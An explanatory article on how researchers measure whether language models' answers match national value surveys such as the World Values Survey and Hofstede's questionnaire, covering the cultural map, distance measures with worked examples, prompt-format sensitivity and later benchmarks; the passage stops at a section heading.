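# How training-data filters and prompt framing affect a language model's alignment with cultural values

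## What are cultural values, and what does it mean for a model to match them?

Cultural value alignment is the degree to which a language model's answers to questions about values match those of a given human population. Researchers measure it by asking the model questions from existing surveys of thousands of people and comparing the answers. The term does not imply that a closer match is better. It is narrower than "alignment" in AI safety, which usually means getting a system to do what its developers or users intend.

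The World Values Survey (WVS), a cross-national survey of values and beliefs, includes a commonly used question about how important God is in the respondent's life, answered on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 10 (very important). Of the 3,200 Indonesians who answered in 2018, 87.6% chose 10, according to the WVS's *Importance of God (Q164)* (2023). The Nigerian sample was almost identical, with 86.3% choosing 10. In the 2022 Dutch sample, 37% chose 1 and 8.2% chose 10. In the Japanese sample, 4.8% chose 10, while about 16% chose 1 and nearly as many chose 5. These are unweighted shares of the people surveyed, not national estimates.

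A model matches the typical Indonesian answer if it answers 10 and the most common Dutch answer if it answers 1. American answers are harder to match with a single number. In the World Values Survey's 2017 American sample, 39.3% chose 10, 15.7% chose 1, and the rest chose numbers in between. The average was about 6.7, but only 5.9% of the sample chose 7.

### Values, knowledge and language ability

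Values are beliefs about what is desirable that guide people's choices across many situations. This is roughly the definition in *AI Psychometrics*, a study that gave psychological questionnaires to language models. Cultural values are the ones that members of a society more or less share; *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (Eriksson and Gerlach, 2021) gives views on equality, justice and liberty as examples. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022), an early test of models against value surveys, distinguishes values from morals, which involve a judgement of right and wrong. The surveys do not strictly follow this distinction, since some questions ask whether abortion or homosexuality can ever be justified.

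The Dutch social scientist Geert Hofstede, whose questionnaire is one of the standard references, compares culture to an onion. In *The concept of culture*, an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he puts symbols such as words, dress and flags in the outer skin, heroes and rituals beneath it, and values at the core. Outsiders can see the outer layers, which he calls practices, but may miss their meaning. They can only infer values from what people do, including how people answer questionnaires, and Hofstede warns against always taking those answers literally.

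Tests of a model's cultural knowledge mostly cover facts and the outer layers, such as which dish a family serves at a festival, how to greet an older relative, or when a country became independent. An Indonesian and a Dutch person could look up the answers and agree on them. The question about God has no correct answer to look up, only a pattern of replies in a population. A model could answer every question about Indonesian holidays correctly and still rate God's importance as a typical Dutch respondent would.

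Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) reasoned that a model may communicate well in a language and still misrepresent the people who speak it. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, they therefore compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with World Values Survey data.

### The surveys that serve as the human reference

The WVS started in 1981 as an offshoot of the European Values Study, and national teams repeat it about every five years in rounds called waves. The questionnaire covers topics including trust, religion, migration, corruption, security and political participation. It has about 250 questions, according to *World Values Survey*, a page by the Institute for Futures Studies, a Swedish research institute that works with the data. Studies of language models usually use the seventh wave (2017 to 2022) as their reference.

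For that wave, the World Values Survey targeted residents aged 18 or over (16 or 17 where people vote at that age) who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. It required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million people, and at least 1,500 in large and varied countries such as China and the United States. Most interviews were face to face, although people in Australia, Canada and the Netherlands filled in the questionnaire themselves. Each national team had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

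Survey methods varied by country within those rules. In New Zealand, the World Values Survey team mailed questionnaires to people on the electoral roll. In South Korea, Gallup Korea left out Jeju Island because it holds less than 1% of the population, according to the World Values Survey's sample design. Some countries also lack answers on whole subjects. In Religion Unplugged's *What The World Values Survey Reveals About Global Belief In God*, the political scientist Ryan Burge could use only 54 of 64 countries for questions about religion.

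The seventh wave closed with an update in April 2024 that added India and Uzbekistan. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the combined file of the two surveys covers more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries or regions. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*. As long as the seventh wave remains the reference, researchers are comparing 2026 models with opinions that people mostly gave four to nine years earlier.

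Many studies use only ten indicators from the WVS, the ones behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed this map, which plots countries on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the place of religion in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes this second axis as the degree to which people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin.

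Five indicators define each axis. *Inglehart’s values*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, gives their wording. *World Value Survey Data*, International Futures' documentation for a forecasting model, reports how strongly each indicator correlated with its axis across 65 societies in the 1990s.

| Axis | Subject of the question | Answer at the traditional or survival end | Correlation with the axis |
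|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God | Very important | .91 |
| | Qualities children should learn | Obedience and religious faith, over independence and determination | .88 |
| | Abortion | Never justifiable | .78 |
| | National pride | Very proud | .78 |
| | Greater respect for authority in future | A good thing | .72 |
| Survival to self-expression | Aims for the country | Order and stable prices, over free speech and more say in government | .86 |
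| | Happiness | Not very happy | .81 |
| | Homosexuality | Never justifiable | .78 |
| | Signing a petition | Has not and would not | .77 |
| | Trust in other people | One must be very careful | .56 |

Dozens of other WVS questions follow the same two axes. Five questions per axis were enough to reproduce them, and a short list is convenient for testing a model. Two of the indicators combine more than one answer. For example, the indicator on aims for the country uses a respondent's first and second choices from four goals. The score is 1 if both choices concern order or prices, 3 if both concern free speech or having a say, and 2 if they are mixed.

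Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, set out how ten answers become a point on the map. Analysts standardise each person's answers and apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of the answers along which people differ most. They then rotate the result so that each question counts mainly towards one axis. Every respondent ends up with two scores, PC1 and PC2, which the analysts rescale:

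- survival to self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38
- traditional to secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' positions. The same calculation gives a position for a model that has answered the ten questions. In the data that Greco and colleagues used, the two components explained 39% of the variation among individuals, so the map omits much of the difference between people, even on these ten questions. The boundaries of the "cultural zones" on published versions are even less precise because people draw them by hand.

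Hofstede's approach came out of business research. In the 1970s he analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of the computer company IBM in 40 countries. The answers made little sense to him person by person, but the national averages fell into a pattern, and he turned that pattern into dimensions on which every country has a score. The current version has six:

- power distance: how far less powerful people expect and accept inequality
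- uncertainty avoidance: how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations
- individualism as against collectivism: whether people look after themselves and their close family or belong to cohesive groups that protect them in return for loyalty
- masculinity as against femininity: how sharply emotional roles differ between men and women
- long-term as against short-term orientation: whether people direct their efforts to the future or to the present and past
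- indulgence as against restraint: how freely people gratify the desire to enjoy life

The Values Survey Module (VSM) is the questionnaire for these dimensions. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 value questions, four for each dimension, and six questions on the respondent's background. Each value question has five possible answers. For example, respondents rate how important it would be to have a boss they can respect or how important thrift is in private life, and they report how often they feel nervous or how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. Much of the questionnaire concerns work and none of it mentions God, so a model could match a country closely on one instrument and poorly on the other.

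According to its official page, the *Values Survey Module* may be used only to compare matched samples from two or more societies, not to assess individuals or a single country. Hofstede's *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013) defines matched samples as alike in every measurable respect except nationality, as IBM staff in the same seven occupations were. The restriction exists, he writes, because new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries but not the published scores. He criticises two researchers who gave the questionnaire to students in Sharjah and expressed surprise that the scores differed from those of Arab IBM employees around 1970.

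A language model does not match any sample of office workers, so comparing its VSM score with a published national score repeats the Sharjah mistake. Asking one model to answer as a Turk and then as a German, and comparing the gap between its answers with the gap between the two countries, is closer to what Hofstede intended. Another problem is that the published country data come from the original VSM, not its revisions, as Eriksson and Gerlach note. The two traditions are also not fully independent, because the scores for long-term orientation and indulgence draw heavily on the WVS, as *Religiosity, neutrality, fairness, skepticism, and societal tranquility* points out.

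### How a model is made

Developers usually start with a web crawl, an automated copy of a very large number of web pages, and then filter it. A training-data filter is a rule or classifier that determines which documents stay in the dataset, for example by removing duplicates, spam or pages with certain words. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict text by training on the remaining documents. XLM-R, one of the three models Arora and colleagues tested in 2022, learned from 2.5 terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages.

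A pretrained model continues text and does not yet behave like an assistant. Given the question about God, it might continue with a number, a sermon or the next item in a questionnaire. Post-training makes it behave more like an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on demonstrations of good answers. In preference or reward training, people or automated systems score the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each step could change the model's answer about God, because the people who write demonstrations and score answers have their own values.

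Outsiders can rarely tell how each training step affected a commercial model's values. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the Inglehart-Welzel map and found GPT-3.5-turbo markedly more secular than GPT-3. They suggest human feedback as a cause, because OpenAI introduced it between the two models. They call their account of the later models speculation because so little has been published about the training.

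The last step is the prompt, the text that a user or application sends to the finished model. It affects only the current answer and does not change the model's parameters.

People can directly influence whose values a model expresses at two points in this sequence. Developers choose the training text when they filter the crawl and select material for post-training. Users and application builders choose the prompt, including its language and whether it names a country. Anyone can reword a prompt in seconds, but a user cannot reverse the choice of training text. A prompt that asks for an Indonesian answer can therefore draw only on what the model learned in training.

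### Default match, adaptation and prediction

Researchers use "alignment" for three different results, and a model can achieve one without the others.

A model matches a population by default when its answers resemble that population's even when the prompt names no country, identity or point of view. To measure these default answers, Tao and colleagues told each model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the answers over ten variants of that wording.

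Adaptation means that a model's answers move towards a population when the prompt asks for it. The same researchers added to their instruction that the average human being it described was born and lives in a particular country. GPT-4o's default answers were 0.20 units from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. When the prompt named the country, the distance to Jordan fell to 0.36, but the distance to Finland rose to 2.43. Which country GPT-4o matches better therefore depends on whether we measure default match or adaptation. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) defines cultural alignment as adaptation, meaning how faithfully a model reproduces a group's answers when it plays a member of that group.

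Prediction means accurately estimating other people's values. WorldValuesBench, a test that Greco and colleagues draw on, gives the model a person's demographic details and scores the rating it predicts for that person. This is close to cultural knowledge, except that the facts are about values. A model might correctly estimate that nearly nine in ten Indonesians choose 10 for the importance of God, yet choose 3 when the prompt names no country. A model can also predict well but adapt crudely. If it answers 10 every time it plays an American, it gives the most common American answer but misrepresents most of the sample.

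All three comparisons normally use the country as the unit, largely because the surveys publish their results by country. BBVA OpenMind's essay also lists regional, occupational and gender cultures, and Hofstede calls it a common error to apply a society's scores to its individual members. Answers to the questions that form a dimension correlate across nations, but they usually do not correlate across individuals, and may even be negatively correlated.

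Using language to define a culture does not solve the problem. Arora and colleagues paired each of 13 languages with one country, such as German with Germany and Bengali with Bangladesh, but acknowledge that people speak these languages across wider regions and in diasporas. The WVS samples people by where they live, so the Dutch average includes recent immigrants to the Netherlands but excludes Dutch emigrants. Speakers of a language below the survey's 15% threshold may have to answer in another language.

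## How is a model's answer compared with a country's survey answers?

Researchers convert the model's answers and the country's survey answers into percentages for each answer option, then calculate how far apart the percentages are. Early studies did this for groups within the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to countries around the world with a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. Later studies vary almost every step, so two of them can give different scores for the same model and country.

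### Choosing and asking the questions

GlobalOpinionQA takes 353 of its 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the WVS and the other 2,203 from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Most of the questions concern politics, policy and particular countries or regions, so a close match between a model's answers and a country's is better evidence about political opinions than about religion or family life.

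Researchers who use only the WVS must decide which questions make sense for a model. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, left out questions that require actual experience and kept 144. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, kept 101 and dropped questions on subjects such as happiness, health and trust in family. The Inglehart-Welzel map uses ten fixed indicators, including happiness and national pride, so Tao and colleagues had to ask GPT-4o how happy it was and how proud it was of its nationality.

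Durmus and colleagues had the model itself translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Native speakers rated 100 of the translated questions, and the average ratings were between 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5. Liu and colleagues took the questions from the official WVS questionnaires, so the model received the same wording as the respondents. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used English throughout to keep a model's language ability from affecting its score, but this means the model is given a different text from the one many respondents answered.

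The prompt then has to produce an answer that a program can score. Tao and colleagues told the models to reply with a number and give no reasons. Durmus and colleagues listed the options by letter and wrote the start of the model's reply, stopping just before the letter. They also shuffled the options and found that their main conclusions largely held. One of their printed prompts lists a scale from 0 to 10 out of order, with the top answer, "Very important", between 1 and 2.

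### Obtaining a distribution from a model

A survey produces a distribution of answers, while a model normally gives one answer. Durmus and colleagues got a distribution from a single prompt by recording the probability that the model assigned to each option's letter. These probabilities tend to be concentrated on one option, especially after training on human feedback. On a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it in the survey.

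Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether part of a model's apparent error comes from how its answer is read. They told models how often a biased coin lands on heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages directly.

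GPT-4's error on survey and book-preference questions about named groups also depended on how the researchers read its answer. Meister and colleagues measured the error by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The average error was 0.55 when they used the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the options, 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers, and 0.23 when it stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than this baseline with the first method and better with the other two.

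Stated percentages have since become common. Hu and colleagues use them for post-trained models and option probabilities for pretrained models. However, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B struggle to give well-calibrated percentages.

The prompt in that study asks the model to estimate how a described group answered an actual survey. This tests how well the model predicts the group's answers, not how closely the model's default answers match them. Scores from stated percentages should therefore not be ranked together with scores from direct answers.

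Rystrøm and colleagues asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, rather than asking direct questions. GPT-3.5-turbo then labelled each imagined reply as for or against. They ranked the topics by the share of replies in favour and compared this ranking with the one in the human data. Because a rank correlation doesn't measure the overall level of support, a model that overstated support by 20 percentage points on every topic would still correlate perfectly with the population.

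### Missing answers and survey weights

Some respondents answer "don't know". Durmus and colleagues kept this as an option, so a model also had to reproduce the share of people who chose it. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) and *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) treated it as missing. Suppose a fifth of a sample answers "don't know" and 30% of the rest choose option 2. A model that always picks option 2 agrees with 30% of the sample if researchers remove the "don't know" answers, but with only 24% if they keep them.

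Measures that depend on the order of the options have no natural place for "don't know" and have similar difficulty with neutral replies. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes "Refused" and gives an option such as "No difference" the average value of the other options, which is 2.5 on a four-point scale.

Models also refuse to answer some questions. Tao and colleagues recorded refusals as empty values, and GPT-3.5-turbo had no position for Libya because it refused to answer the question on homosexuality. Wedgwood and colleagues report coverage, the share of questions with a usable answer. When they asked how a person from a given country would answer, coverage was 96.7% for GPT-5.4 and 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models' averages therefore cover different sets of questions, and a model may well refuse most often on questions where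 its answers would have been furthest from the population's. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate beside its scores and also examines the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options when it refuses.

Survey answers can also be missing. Tao and colleagues left Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan off their map because the data lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

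The remaining human answers become percentages. Survey teams supply a weight for each respondent, so that groups that are too large or too small in the sample count in proportion to their share of the population. The weighted share for an option is:

- share choosing option k = total weight of respondents who chose k / total weight of respondents who gave a valid answer

Saha and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues apply the weights, while the formulas in Durmus and colleagues and in Liu and colleagues count respondents without weighting them. Weighting may matter little for many questions. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* that it changed their measure of the differences between six countries by only 0.80%, though they used six WVS questions.

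The choice of respondents can matter more. Wedgwood and colleagues compare each answer with those of people interviewed in the same language in the same country, so their "Canada" includes only Canadians interviewed in French. Survey estimates from small groups are also noisy. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a group of 15 respondents with one of 350. If 40% of a population would choose an option, the standard error of the estimate is about 13 percentage points with 15 respondents and under 3 with 350.

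### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose 40% of people choose option 1 on a four-point question, 30% choose option 2, 20% choose option 3 and 10% choose option 4. A model picks option 2 every time. In the formulas below, p(k) is the share of people who choose option k, q(k) is the share of the model's answers that are option k, and K is the number of options.

**Mean-based score.** Zahraei and colleagues call their version the Normalised Value Alignment Score:

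- score = 1 − |model's mean − human mean| / (highest option − lowest option)

The human mean is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 2. The model's mean is also 2, so the score is a perfect 1.0, even though 70% of people gave a different answer. The mean doesn't measure disagreement, so a population split evenly between options 1 and 3 would give the same result. Zahraei and colleagues therefore add distribution-based measures wherever the spread of answers matters to their argument.

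**Total variation.** This is half the sum of the gaps between the shares:

- total variation = ½ × Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

The gaps are 0.4, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.70. This is the proportion of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution. The distance between options doesn't affect the measure, so changing an answer from option 2 to option 1 counts the same as changing it to option 4.

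The formula also assumes that the model's shares add up to 1. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a model whose raw probabilities for the listed options were almost all near zero, because most of the probability went to other text. Total variation then cannot exceed about 0.5, so a model that gives almost no probability to any option would appear closer to the population than the model that always picks option 2. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this error.

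**Normalised Wasserstein distance.** Also known as the earth mover's distance, this measure takes account of how far answers have to move. Let F(k) be the share of answers at option k or below:

- normalised Wasserstein distance = Σ |Fp(k) − Fq(k)| / (K − 1)

The cumulative human shares are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, and the model's are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The gaps add up to 0.8, and dividing by 3 gives a distance of 0.27. Liu and colleagues subtract this distance from 1, so the alignment score would be 0.73.

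The measure treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from "agree" to "disagree" may mean more than the step from "strongly agree" to "agree". It also favours the middle of the scale. Among models that always give the same answer, the one that gives the median answer has the lowest distance.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence.** This compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, m(k) = (p(k) + q(k)) / 2:

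- divergence = ½ × Σ p(k) log₂(p(k) / m(k)) + ½ × Σ q(k) log₂(q(k) / m(k))

The midpoint is 20%, 65%, 10% and 5%. The two sums are 0.37 and 0.62, and their average is 0.49 bits. Zero means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

Like total variation, Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the answers. If every person answers 1, as in an example from Zhao and colleagues, such measures give the same result for a model that always answers 2 as for one that always answers 10. Published figures are also easy to misread because, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) points out, authors use JSD for both the divergence and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon *distance*. In the earlier example, the distance is 0.70, and the similarity score that Durmus and colleagues use, 1 minus the distance, is 0.30.

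The measures can rank models differently. This table compares four imaginary models with the same population. Higher is better for the mean-based score, and lower is better for the other measures.

| Model's answers | Mean-based score | Total variation | Normalised Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Always option 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
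| Always option 4 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Each option 25% of the time | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

A model that always gives option 1, the most common human answer, scores better than one that always picks option 2 on total variation and Jensen-Shannon, but worse on the other two measures. The blind guess scores best on three of the four measures.

Because a blind guess can do so well, Hu and colleagues score a model relative to one, using the formula 100 × (1 − total variation / total variation of a blind guess). A score of 0 means the model does as well as a blind guess, and 100 means a perfect match. On this question, the model that always picks option 2 scores −250. The benchmark divides by the blind guess's average total variation over each dataset, which avoids dividing by zero when people split evenly on a question.

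Comparing only the most common answers would miss many changes in opinion, though it would be simpler. The share of Bangladeshi respondents who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% by 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer. In the survey data of Saha and colleagues, the most common answer stayed the same in 68.2% of the cases where opinion had changed.

The spread of human answers also limits how closely a model that always gives the same answer can match them. On the question about God, always answering 10 gives a total variation of 0.12 from the Indonesian sample and 0.61 from the American one, although 10 is the most common answer in both. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested whether more diverse countries were harder for models to match and found no consistent link. With prompts in each country's language, the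 median correlation across eight models was 0.18. However, the study measured diversity by the differences between demographic groups within a country, which is not quite the same as the spread of individual answers.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a separate check on answers that few people give, because no single number shows which opinions a model leaves out. Error averaged over countries can also be low even when national differences are missing. Chae and colleagues demonstrated this with WVS answers from six countries by replacing each country's distribution with the average of all six. This removed every national difference, but the resulting Jensen-Shannon error was only 9.3% of the median error they measured in real models.

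One way to check whether a model preserves the differences between countries is to calculate how far countries lie from their common average in the model's answers, then divide that by the same figure for people's survey answers. A result below 100% means the model understates the differences, and a result above 100% means it exaggerates them. Across four open models, the prompting method that usually had the smallest errors for individual countries also understated the differences most.

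### Distances on the map and on Hofstede's dimensions

To place a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map, Tao and colleagues standardised its ten answers with the means and standard deviations of the human data. They then applied the question weights from the human analysis and rescaled the two scores. The distance to a country is the length of the straight line between the two points:

- map distance = √((difference on survival to self-expression)² + (difference on traditional to secular-rational)²)

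This distance does not run from 0 to 1, so it is not directly comparable with the measures above. Errors can also cancel out, because ten answers are reduced to two coordinates. For example, a model whose answers give God too little importance and are too strict about abortion may have exactly the same coordinates as the country.

Hofstede's dimensions combine four questions each. For power distance, the formula is:

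- power distance = 35 × (m7 − m2) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + C

Here m7 is the mean answer to question 7 of the Values Survey Module, and C is a constant that moves the scores into a convenient range. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) sets C to bring the midpoint to 50, while *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) sets it to zero. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) normalises the results to between 0 and 100. The choice of C affects a model's distance from a published national score but not the gap between two of the model's own answers, which is another reason to compare gaps, as Hofstede recommended.

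The large multipliers suit averages over many people because those averages vary little. A model can give the same answer in every run, so a one-point change in its answer to question 7 moves its power distance score by 35 points. *The American Ghost in the Machine* follows Hofstede's advice to collect 50 questionnaires per population, but 50 runs of one model vary much less than 50 people do.

The last step is to combine the differences on the six dimensions into one number. *The American Ghost in the Machine* adds up the absolute differences, while *CulFiT* (2025) takes the square root of the sum of their squares. If a model is 10 points off on every dimension, the first method gives 60 and the second about 24.

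### Shift and directional alignment

All these measures describe one set of answers. To study the effect of a prompt, researchers have to compare the model's new answer with its default answer and with the human data. Wedgwood and colleagues use two quantities, where d is normalised Wasserstein distance for ordered questions and total variation for unordered ones:

- shift = d(new answer, default answer)
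- directional alignment = d(default answer, human answers) − d(new answer, human answers)

Directional alignment is positive when the prompt brings the model closer to the population and negative when it moves the model away. For example, if a model's default is option 2 and it switches to option 4 when the prompt names the country, the shift is 0.67. Its distance from the population in the worked example rises from 0.27 to 0.67, so directional alignment is −0.40.

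The sign of directional alignment can depend on the distance measure. If the same model switches from option 2 to option 1, its normalised Wasserstein distance from the country's answers rises from 0.27 to 0.33, so directional alignment is −0.07. But its total variation distance falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so directional alignment would be +0.10 if it used that measure instead.

Real models' answers can also shift without getting closer to a country's survey answers. Naming Finland, for example, moved GPT-4o further from Finland on the map. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, changing only the language of the question moved GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average, with a directional alignment of −0.005.

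Directional alignment also has a maximum that differs by country, because a prompt cannot remove more distance than there was at the start. GPT-4o's default answers were only 0.20 units from Finland's, so no prompt could have moved them closer by more than that. Countries far from a model's default can therefore add larger gains to an average of directional alignment.

Wedgwood and colleagues' distances also have a minimum above zero. They report 21,008 responses, exactly one for each combination of four models, 13 language-country pairs, four prompts and 101 questions. Each response is so a single answer, which cannot perfectly match a population whose answers are divided. For the population in the worked example, the lowest possible distance is 0.27.

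### From countries to individuals, and later benchmarks

GlobalOpinionQA treats each country as one distribution of answers, while WorldValuesBench uses individual respondents' answers. To build WorldValuesBench, Zhao and colleagues turned the seventh wave of the WVS into more than 20 million examples, each of which pairs a person's demographic details and a value question with that person's answer. The dataset covers 239 value questions and 42 demographic ones. They put 70% of the respondents into a training set and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

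A smaller test, which Greco and colleagues were still using in 2026, uses a selection of 36 questions and 8,280 examples. The prompt gives a person's country, education and urban or rural residence, and the model predicts a rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within 0.2 of the survey answers, in normalised Wasserstein distance, on 75.0% of the questions, and within 0.1 on 33.3%. Mixtral-8x7B did almost as well at the 0.2 threshold, while Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B did worse than a blind guess. The 0.2 threshold is not very demanding, since a blind guess in the worked example has a distance of 0.17.

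Although the model predicts one person at a time, Zhao and colleagues pool the predictions before scoring them. If a model swapped the answers of an urban Indonesian and an urban Japanese respondent, its score would not change. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) examined this weakness with an American attitude survey and a value survey of 63 countries. Models reproduced the overall distributions reasonably well but failed to reproduce individuals' answers.

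Nothing has fully replaced GlobalOpinionQA. Hu and colleagues made it one of 20 datasets in SimBench, which also covers economic games and moral dilemmas. The best of the 45 models they tested in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100. Liu and colleagues applied the country comparison to newer models, including GPT-5, and to eight languages.

Another successor, ChronoCulture, contains 10,360 pairs of surveys that asked the same country the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. Saha and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to predict the percentages for both years, and kept the questions on which each model showed some basic knowledge of the country. In 80% to 87% of the pairs where opinion had changed, a model's two predictions were both closer to one year's results than to the other's. A model can therefore match a country's answers in the seventh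 wave without tracking how that country's values change.

Older survey results are also a problem because they may be in a new model's training data. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* uses 500 GlobalOpinionQA items but adds 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. All the models in the study have reported training cutoffs or release dates before those polls began, so they could not have learned the results in training.

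## How far can these scores be trusted?

A distance between a model and a country means little if a different layout of the same question would produce a different distance. Researchers test for this by changing something that should not matter, such as the order of the options, and recording how far the answers move. That movement can then be compared with the differences between countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports a standard deviation between countries of 0.114, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with complete data for 15 countries. A change of layout that moves a model's answers by more than this could make the model resemble a different country.

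### Option order, wording and scale format

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets about values and opinions, including questions from the WVS. They gave Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models several versions of each question. They turned off random sampling so that only a change in the prompt could change the answer. Their consistency score is the share of versions that produced the model's most frequent answer to a question, so a score of 1 means the answer never changed.

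| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value and opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Spacing, capitals and separators | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Reordering the options changed the models' answers far more than rewording did. A model that tends to pick the first option will give a new answer whenever the order changes. Answers to factual questions changed too, so part of the problem is that these models handle lists of options badly, whatever the subject. Kamal and colleagues name only the model families, so their figures may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

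Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the direction of the answer scale and, separately, asked for the option's text instead of its number. Every model's answers changed significantly, often by more than the yardstick of 0.114. Their formula may understate the change because it weights the average answer in each format by that format's share of the data. With two equally common formats, it gives half the gap between the averages.

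Shuffling the answer options also affects scores on the Values Survey Module. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) gave the survey to six Llama 2, Qwen and Mixtral models, which answered as 54 imaginary people from nine countries. After shuffling, most models kept a similar pattern of high and low answers, but their scores on the six dimensions shifted. On a measure where 1 means that this shift is as large as the differences between real nations, Llama-2-13B scored 0.23 and Qwen-14B scored 1.03.

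The answer scale can also make scores unreliable. In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine* (2026), models could not reliably spread probabilities over ten-point scales, the format of the WVS question about God. Their answers sometimes depended on whether "God" had a capital letter. A scale with only numbers also doesn't show which end is which. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) suggests this is why a model ranked countries backwards on some European Social Survey questions. If so, labelling the two ends should correct the ranking without changing the model.

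Adding a middle option to the answer scale can make a model's apparent preferences disappear. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. When Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some of the 11 countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. It isn't obvious which format is more accurate. A forced choice can turn a negligible leaning into a ranking, while a neutral option lets a cautious model avoid the question. The VSM has a middle option, but the four-point and ten-point WVS scales do not.

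Even with identical questions, the result depends on how researchers generate the model's answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four small open models and measured the mean squared difference between their answers and national averages. By the same measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When Mistral 7B gave reasons before each answer, its difference from the United States was 0.022 with random sampling, about the same as between two Western countries. The difference rose to 0.188 when the model always chose the most probable next word, which is larger than between any two countries in the comparison.

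### Making a model choose

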